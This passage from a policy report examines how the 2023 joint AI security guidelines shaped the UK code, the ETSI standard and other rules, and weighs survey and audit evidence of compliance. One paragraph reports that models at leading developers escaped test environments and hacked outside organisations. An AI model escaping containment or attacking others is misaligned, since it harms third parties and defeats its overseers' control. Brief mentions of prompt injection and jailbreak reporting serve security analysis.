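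The final version, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), has 13 principles, five of which still share their titles with 2023 guidelines. The new principle covers the end of a system's life, which the guidelines mention only in a clause. The code also names who should carry out most provisions, mainly developers or "system operators", its term for organisations that deploy AI.

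In the code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The code is voluntary, but the government expects those who adopt it to meet at least all the requirements. The table shows how four requests from 2023 changed in the code.

| Subject | 2023 guidelines | Draft code, 2024 | Final code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Share hashes or signatures of model files and datasets as soon as training ends | Documentation *should* include hashes or signatures | Developers *shall* release hashes of model components that they make available to others |
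| Recovery | Be able to restore a known good state | Operators *shall* be able to restore one | Operators *shall* plan for recovery from attacks on AI, and *should* ensure that they can restore a known good state |
| Testing | Release only after effective evaluation, such as benchmarking and red teaming | Developers *shall* test, and evaluations *should* involve red teaming or other adversarial testing | Developers and operators *shall* test, and *should* use independent testers |
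| Audit logs | Give customers high-quality logs at no extra charge | No request for free logs | No request for free logs |

The request for hashes became firmer, but it no longer mentions datasets or timing. The request on recovery became weaker, because an operator can now meet every "shall" with a tested recovery plan, even if it can't guarantee a return to a known good state. The UK government attributes both changes to respondents' feedback. It cut red teaming because some respondents found the testing provisions too prescriptive and because there was no agreed international framework for red teaming.

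The draft already left out free audit logs, so the consultation can't explain their disappearance.

The code also became more realistic about public training data. Under the draft, developers were to validate that such data wouldn't compromise their security. The final code instead requires them to document where the data came from, and recommends recording at least the web address and collection date. A developer can then check whether it used a web page that later turns out to be poisoned.

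The code also strengthened the 2023 rule that providers should warn users about risks they can't remove. Developers "shall" tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators "shall" tell end users.

### The European standard

The British government took its code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which issued a technical specification in April 2025. ETSI adopted a revised version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as a European Standard on 8 December 2025, just over two years after the guidelines came out.

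The standard repeats the British provisions almost word for word. It even says one group of stakeholders exists because "the voluntary Code" placed expectations on others, without explaining which code it means. The standard's 25 listed references include the 2023 guidelines but not the British code.

Counting citations would therefore miss the standard's closest source and understate the influence of the guidelines. The standard cites the guidelines under seven of its 13 principles, but not under the principle on updates, which repeats their advice to treat major updates as new versions and to offer preview access. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* names both the guidelines and the British code as foundations of the standard.

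The standard meets the third grade, borrowed wording, mostly through the code. It doesn't reach the fourth grade for companies, which can ignore it unless a contract or law requires them to follow it. National standards bodies, however, had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its version, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), the following week.

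The guidelines contain no test of compliance, a weakness that the move to ETSI has also addressed. ETSI refers readers to a companion specification for assessing AI systems against the standard. Assessors still have to judge some provisions case by case, because the standard still uses phrases such as "proportionate protections".

### Singapore's guidelines

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore signed the 2023 guidelines and published its own in October 2024. Its *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) lists the British and American text among several sources.

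The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) reuses wording from the 2023 joint guidelines. Its headings include "Identify, track and protect AI-related assets" and "Release AI systems responsibly", and it calls it good practice to release systems "only after subjecting them to appropriate and effective security" checks. The Singaporean guidelines are explicitly not mandatory.

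Singapore also made changes. Its guidelines are for organisations that adopt AI, whereas the 2023 text is mainly for providers. They also included an end-of-life stage three months before the final British code did. The British implementation guide by Sotiropoulos cites Singapore's guidelines and the 2024 deployment guidance, so ideas may now be passing in both directions, though the guide does no more than cite the 2024 guidance.

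The advice could also become binding through Australia's Information Security Manual, US defence contracts, and the rules of financial and health regulators. A requirement for access controls or security tests in one of these documents wouldn't prove that the joint guidance influenced it, because both practices are much older. A citation or distinctive shared wording would be better evidence.

### The EU AI Act

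Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and mentions data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. These provisions resemble the 2023 guidelines, but the guidelines can't have been their source because the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 already contained a similar article.

The European Commission's proposal for the EU AI Act probably influenced the guidelines, rather than the reverse. The guidelines' definition of "provider" closely follows the one in the proposal, and the UK NCSC and its partners cite a policy paper about the Act in their notes.

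The European Standard could link the guidance to the EU AI Act. Under EU law, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, but only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. ETSI explains that its "developers" can be providers under the Act, but matching terms don't create this presumption. Estonia's catalogue entry for ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists no related directive or regulation. Cadzow's slides on ETSI's work, *Polish presidency AI workshop*, list the comparison with the AI Act as a separate project. A company that meets the standard therefore shouldn't assume that it also complies with Article 15 of the Act.

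### How voluntary advice can acquire legal weight

Advice can have legal consequences even if no parliament makes it binding. The hypothetical examples below show how this could happen through contracts, insurance, regulators and courts.

A contract is the most direct way to make the guidance binding. Suppose the motor insurer from the earlier example licenses its claims assistant to brokers and promises to meet the ETSI standard, which says operators "shall" tell users before they update a model. If the insurer changes the model without notice, it has broken its contract. The brokers wouldn't have to show that it was careless, but they would have to prove that the breach caused them a loss. The contract might also limit the compensation, as AI suppliers' terms often do. A promise to follow the 2023 guidelines would be harder to enforce, because the parties could argue about what counts as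 "appropriate".

ETSI also encourages companies to pass the standard on to their suppliers. Developers and operators "shall" investigate outside providers and "should" ensure that those providers follow it. Contracts with cloud companies "should" support compliance with the standard's infrastructure provisions. If a large customer demands compliance, the requirement could therefore reach suppliers that the customer has never dealt with.

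Insurers can turn advice into questions on an application form. Suppose the hospital group applies for cyberattack insurance and the insurer asks whether independent experts test its AI systems. If the group wrongly answers yes, the insurer may be able to reduce or refuse a later claim, depending on the policy and the law. If it truthfully answers no, it might pay more for the insurance. The group therefore has a financial reason to carry out the tests, even if it has never read the guidance.

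Regulators often enforce broad duties. British and EU data protection law, for example, requires "appropriate" security for personal data. If the hospital's model leaked patients' notes, a regulator could compare the hospital's precautions with published advice to help decide whether they met that legal requirement. The UK government refers readers of its code to the data protection regulator's own guidance, which would probably matter more in such a case.

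In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Guidance signed by 23 bodies could help show that a risk was well known and that precautions existed. A court can expect a company to take a precaution even if few others do. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held tug owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios that would have received the weather forecast. Most owners didn't yet supply such radios.

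The guidance wouldn't settle a negligence case by itself. The defendant could point out that the agencies say not every guideline will apply directly to every organisation. The claimant would also have to show that following the advice would probably have prevented the harm. A missing hash for the model file, for instance, is irrelevant if the attacker used prompt injection and never altered the file.

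### Whether to make parts of the advice binding

The UK government said it started with a voluntary code because it needed to understand the evidence better and wanted international agreement first. Countries can agree on advice more easily than on penalties. The government kept regulation under consideration and planned to monitor how many organisations adopted the code.

Another argument for voluntary advice is that agencies can revise it quickly, without waiting for a parliament, but this helps only if they do revise it. The UK government promised in its *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) to keep the code in line with the ETSI standard, yet in May 2026 the code's web page still listed no update since publication. This has done little harm so far because the two texts are nearly identical, but neither mentions AI agents.

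The case for flexibility is stronger. The code says developers and operators "shall" ensure that AI systems withstand adversarial attacks. No provider of a large language model could promise this in the literal sense, since prompt injection may never be fully preventable. The code also says that some risk will remain. If the requirement became law unchanged, regulators would have to decide which successful attacks counted as violations, and companies might not know in advance.

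Companies also worry about cost. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about the code's effects, 62% expected it to affect them financially or in other ways, but very few gave figures. The UK government replied that it believed the damage from a successful attack would outweigh the cost of good security, but it gave no figures. Even if that is true, a provider has little reason to act if its customers bear most of the damage.

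This is the main argument for binding rules, but they need not cover the whole code. Britain published a voluntary code for internet-connected consumer products in 2018 and later built the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act on it. Only three of that code's 13 guidelines became legal duties at first. Makers had to stop using universal default passwords, say how to report flaws, and state how long they would provide security updates. These duties took effect in April 2024, more than five years after the code was published. The precedent supports making a few guidelines binding more than it supports waiting that long to do it.

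For AI, the best candidates for binding requirements are duties that an outsider can check and that don't depend on a particular technique. Developers could be required to disclose weaknesses they can't fix, accept reports of new flaws, and warn customers before changing a model. These duties would need exceptions, because a detailed warning about an attack could help attackers, and an urgent security fix can't always wait until customers have been warned.

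Free audit logs would be another good candidate, because providers can currently charge for logs and still meet both the British code and the European Standard in full.

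## Whether organisations do what the guidance asks

An organisation implements the guidance if it does what the guidance recommends. Awareness of the guidance and a commitment to follow it do not count as implementation. An organisation may also take the recommended steps for reasons unrelated to the guidance. If the hospital group in the earlier example gives its administrators security keys because its insurer demands them, it is doing what the 2024 deployment guidance recommends, even though the guidance played no part in the decision.

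Awareness of guidance, stated adherence to it and actual practice can differ considerably, as figures on Cyber Essentials show. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme for certifying basic protections such as firewalls and software updates. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a yearly survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, 17% of businesses had heard of the scheme and 5% said they adhered to it, but 24% had controls in all five areas it covers. At least 7% of businesses therefore had these controls without having heard of the scheme.

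### Why nobody can count the followers

Unlike Cyber Essentials, the joint guidance on AI has no certificates to count. No agency keeps a register of organisations that follow it or audits them against it, and the 2023 guidelines don't define compliance.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on a similar set of promises, the voluntary commitments the companies had made from July 2023 onwards. The researchers had to write their own test, so they turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and disagreed in 117 of 480 cases, largely because the commitments were vague and the companies' documents varied in detail. The 2023 guidelines would probably cause similar disagreements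 because they use phrases such as "appropriate access controls".

It is also hard to tell what companies would have done without the guidance. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how AI companies handle reports of security flaws. Seven companies changed their rules on AI flaws in 2023, and at least 20 did so in 2024. The increase followed the guidelines, which ask companies to let researchers look for and report flaws. But it also followed the White House commitments, which asked for much the same thing, and rapid growth in AI products. The agencies published the guidelines for everyone at once, so there are no similar companies without access to them to compare against.

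### Surveys of businesses

DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) is the closest thing to a baseline. This British telephone survey covered 350 businesses that used AI or planned to, and took place in January and February 2024, about two months after the guidelines came out. Of the 239 businesses already using AI, 40% said they had specific cybersecurity practices "explicitly regarding the AI technology you deploy", 47% said they did not and 13% didn't know.

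Some of the businesses that said yes may have had little in place. Among the 150 that had such practices or intended to introduce them, 29% couldn't say what the practices were or would be. The most common answer was firewalls for AI (27%), followed by not sharing personal data with third parties (19%). None of the answers DSIT lists is about testing a model against attacks.

The survey also provides little evidence that customers will demand secure products. 39% of the businesses said they did not expect AI companies to build particular security features into their systems, and 33% were unsure.

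The most recent official figures come from the breaches survey, for which interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. DSIT and the Home Office found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of those businesses, 24% had practices to manage AI's security risks, 38% planned to introduce some within 12 months, and 31% had no plans to.

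The 40% and 24% figures cover different groups, so the fall between them doesn't show that businesses became less careful. The 2024 figure covers only businesses already using AI, and that survey deliberately included many medium and large firms. The later figure also includes businesses that were still considering AI and had little reason to have rules for it yet. Of all businesses, 21% had adopted AI tools. If every business with security practices for AI was among them, the share among users would be about 35% (24% × 31 ÷ 21), much closer to the earlier 40%.

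Neither survey included a question about the joint guidance, and both relied on one person in each organisation to report on it. A business might answer yes whether it has tested limits on what its AI agent can spend or just mentions chatbots in its staff handbook.

Much of the joint guidance is general security advice, so ordinary precautions are relevant too. In the breaches survey, 47% of businesses (90% of large ones) required two-factor authentication for at least some access, 34% (73%) had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, and 15% (48%) reviewed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers. One medium-sized firm told interviewers it had bought a customer management system without multi-factor authentication, despite raising the problem beforehand.

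Few businesses seem to get advice directly from the agencies. When businesses named their sources of information on cybersecurity, 1% named the NCSC and 27% named outside consultants or IT providers. The joint guidance could reach businesses through these specialists. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports a survey, from November 2025 to January 2026, of 50 companies that sell AI security services. When asked directly, 92% said they knew the British code of practice based on the 2023 guidelines, and 50% used the code or the related European Standard when creating or selling their services. These sellers have a commercial reason to know the documents, and the survey doesn't show whether their customers followed the advice.

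Surveys by companies that sell security or recovery services can produce much higher figures. CIR Magazine's *UK firms report rise in AI-driven cyber attacks* reports that 85% of organisations polled by Databarracks, which sells disaster recovery services, assess AI risk at least annually. Assessing a risk is easier than managing it, and "AI risk" can include attacks by criminals who use AI, so the official 24% is a better guide to how many ordinary businesses protect their own AI.

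### Audits of government bodies

Auditors can ask for documents instead of relying on answers to a questionnaire. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (May 2026) covers 82 uses of AI at the US Department of Agriculture. Of these, 73 had gone into operation without an authorisation to operate, the formal decision by a senior official to accept a system's risks. The other nine had an authorisation, but two of them lacked required documents in the department's central records, so seven of the 82 had both.

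The inspector general concluded that the department had prioritised adopting AI over security. The audit applied federal and departmental rules, not the joint guidance, and a system without an authorisation can still be well protected. But the department's authorisation requirement dates from 2014 and is binding. A large department neglected this rule for nine out of ten of its AI uses, which is a reason to check whether organisations follow voluntary advice rather than assume that they do.

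Even the total of 82 may be wrong, because staff reported their own uses of AI once a year. The USDA Office of Inspector General warned that relying on such reports can create "a false sense of security". The department agreed to all four of the inspector general's recommendations and expected to finish carrying them out by the end of 2026.

Auditors in the Australian state of New South Wales found similar gaps. Agencies there did not consistently register their uses of AI, according to Inside State Government's *NSW agencies fall short in grants, consultants, purchasing cards and AI audit*. Fewer than half of the agencies reported that they met the state's requirements for protecting against cyber risks and governing them. Seventy-one agencies reported on their security, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. An agency that doesn't know which AI systems it has can't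 follow the 2023 guideline on tracking assets, so on this point the audits do show that agencies failed to do what the guidance asks.

The US Department of Energy's inspector general reported in December 2025 that the department lacks a department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk. In an earlier audit, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, credited the department with issuing AI guidance and appointing a chief AI officer, but said it needed to do more to ensure "responsible and secure use of AI" (Biometric Update, *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*). That audit covered the whole department, so it doesn't show whether CISA follows its own advice.

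### What the contributing companies make public

The companies that helped with the 2023 guidelines knew the advice before anyone else. Four of the recommended practices should be fairly easy to check from outside: security testing before release, a way for researchers to report flaws, hashes or signatures for model files, and free audit logs for customers. The table combines the findings of the two studies above. "Not established" means the findings don't show whether the company follows the practice. The last column gives each company's score on all its White House commitments, which also cover subjects such as watermarking and research on social risks.

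| Company | Security testing before release | Route for reporting flaws | Hashed or signed model files | Free customer logs | White House score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal and external red teaming | Public policy, with rewards that cover AI | Not established | Not established | 83% |
| Anthropic | Red teaming for every risk named in the commitments | Public policy | Not established | Not established | 80% |
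| Google, including DeepMind | Not established | Public policy | Not established | Not established | 77% |
| Microsoft | Not established | Public policy, with rewards that cover AI | Not established | Not established | 73% |
| IBM | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | 53% |
| Inflection, Palantir and Scale AI | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | 37% each |
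| Databricks and Imbue | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not scored |

Neither study covered signed model files or free logs. A researcher could find out which companies provide free logs by checking their price lists and product settings.

Companies have published especially little evidence of how they protect model weights. The 16 companies averaged 17% on that commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three criteria, while IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Scale AI met none. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret. However, at least one company met each criterion, so the others could probably disclose something without helping thieves.

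Contributing to the guidelines is weak evidence of good practice. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies. The eight that contributed averaged about 60%, and the other eight averaged roughly 45%. But four of the contributors were large developers that had founded an industry body on AI safety, and they account for the whole difference. The other four averaged about 41%. The agencies may also have sought help from companies that already took security seriously.

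Companies that have a route for reporting flaws may still exclude some kinds of report. Piao and colleagues found that ten of the 14 policy entries on prompt injection invited reports, compared with three of the 11 on jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules. One reason Google gave for not inviting jailbreak reports was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. OpenAI excluded some problems because it couldn't fix them directly.

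The result also depends on how strictly one reads the guidelines. Of the 264 AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied, 64% had a public route for reporting flaws, as did 92% of the developers of large general models. But the 2023 guidelines also ask providers to give researchers consent to look for flaws. The closest measure of this is a "safe harbour" clause, which promises some legal protection to researchers who follow the rules. Such clauses appeared in 67% of the 48 policies that mention AI and 18% of the other 120. That is about 54 policies in all, so by this measure only about one company in five does what the guidelines ask.

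### Incidents as evidence of gaps

Johnson reported that in the summer of 2026 several leading developers, including three contributors to the 2023 guidelines, said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. In the same report, experts said these environments had lacked technical controls and outside monitoring. The 2023 guidelines already asked providers to restrict what an AI component can do, so companies that knew the advice had failed to apply it well enough in at least some tests. We can't calculate a failure rate from these escapes without knowing how many tests ran safely.

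Comparing the number of incidents at different organisations can also be misleading. In the British breaches survey, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 42% of those with fewer than ten staff. Large businesses generally had better protection, but they are more attractive targets. DSIT and the Home Office suggest that smaller organisations may also notice fewer attacks because they monitor their systems less closely. An organisation that starts keeping proper logs, as the joint guidance recommends, might therefore report more incidents than before.

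### Who probably follows the advice

Large organisations are the most likely to follow the general parts of the guidance, and developers of large models are more likely than other AI companies to have a route for reporting flaws. Small firms that buy finished AI products are probably the least likely to have protection specific to those products. In the 2024 survey, 31% of businesses using off-the-shelf AI had security practices for it, compared with 63% of those that had paid another company to develop theirs, though the second group included only 35 businesses.

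Pressure from customers and insurers may matter more than the advice. Businesses interviewed for the breaches survey said they sought Cyber Essentials because clients asked for it or because insurance was too expensive without it. The share of large businesses that held the certificate rose from 21% to 35% in a year, while the share that required it from suppliers rose from 10% to 26%. These figures are consistent with customers' demands causing the rise in certificates, but they don't prove it.

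This evidence is not enough to estimate how many organisations follow the joint guidance on AI, or how many do so because of it. The surveys cover related practices, and most of the audits concern other rules.

### How researchers could measure an effect

Researchers could start by asking companies whether they had read a particular document, what they changed afterwards and what evidence they have of it. A general business survey would include too few companies that had read it. If 31% of the 2,112 businesses in the breaches survey use or are considering AI, and 1% of those have read the 2023 guidelines, only six or seven could answer. For guidelines aimed at providers, it would be better to start with a list of AI companies, such as the 264 in the study of reporting policies.

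Their answers would still not show what the companies would have done without the guidance, though a randomised trial could. Researchers can't withhold public guidance from some companies, but they could offer others free help with following it. Suppose 304 companies are about to launch AI assistants, and a lottery gives half of them this help. Six months later, testers who don't know which companies received it try the same attacks on all the assistants. If the attacks would succeed at 40% of the companies without help and 25% of those with it, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

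If only half of the companies that were offered help acted on it, the expected difference would shrink from 15 percentage points to 7.5, and the trial would need almost 1,300 companies. The testers would also have to try attacks that aren't among the guidance's examples, or companies could do well by preparing only for those examples.

Such a trial would measure the combined effect of the guidance and expert help, which may be much greater than the effect of publishing a document. To measure the effect of publication alone, the agencies could send their next document to a random half of a group of volunteer companies three months before its general release. Testers could then compare the two halves just before the release. Three months may be too short for large changes, but it would be long enough for companies to turn on protective settings, restrict an agent's permissions or set up a way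 for people to report flaws.
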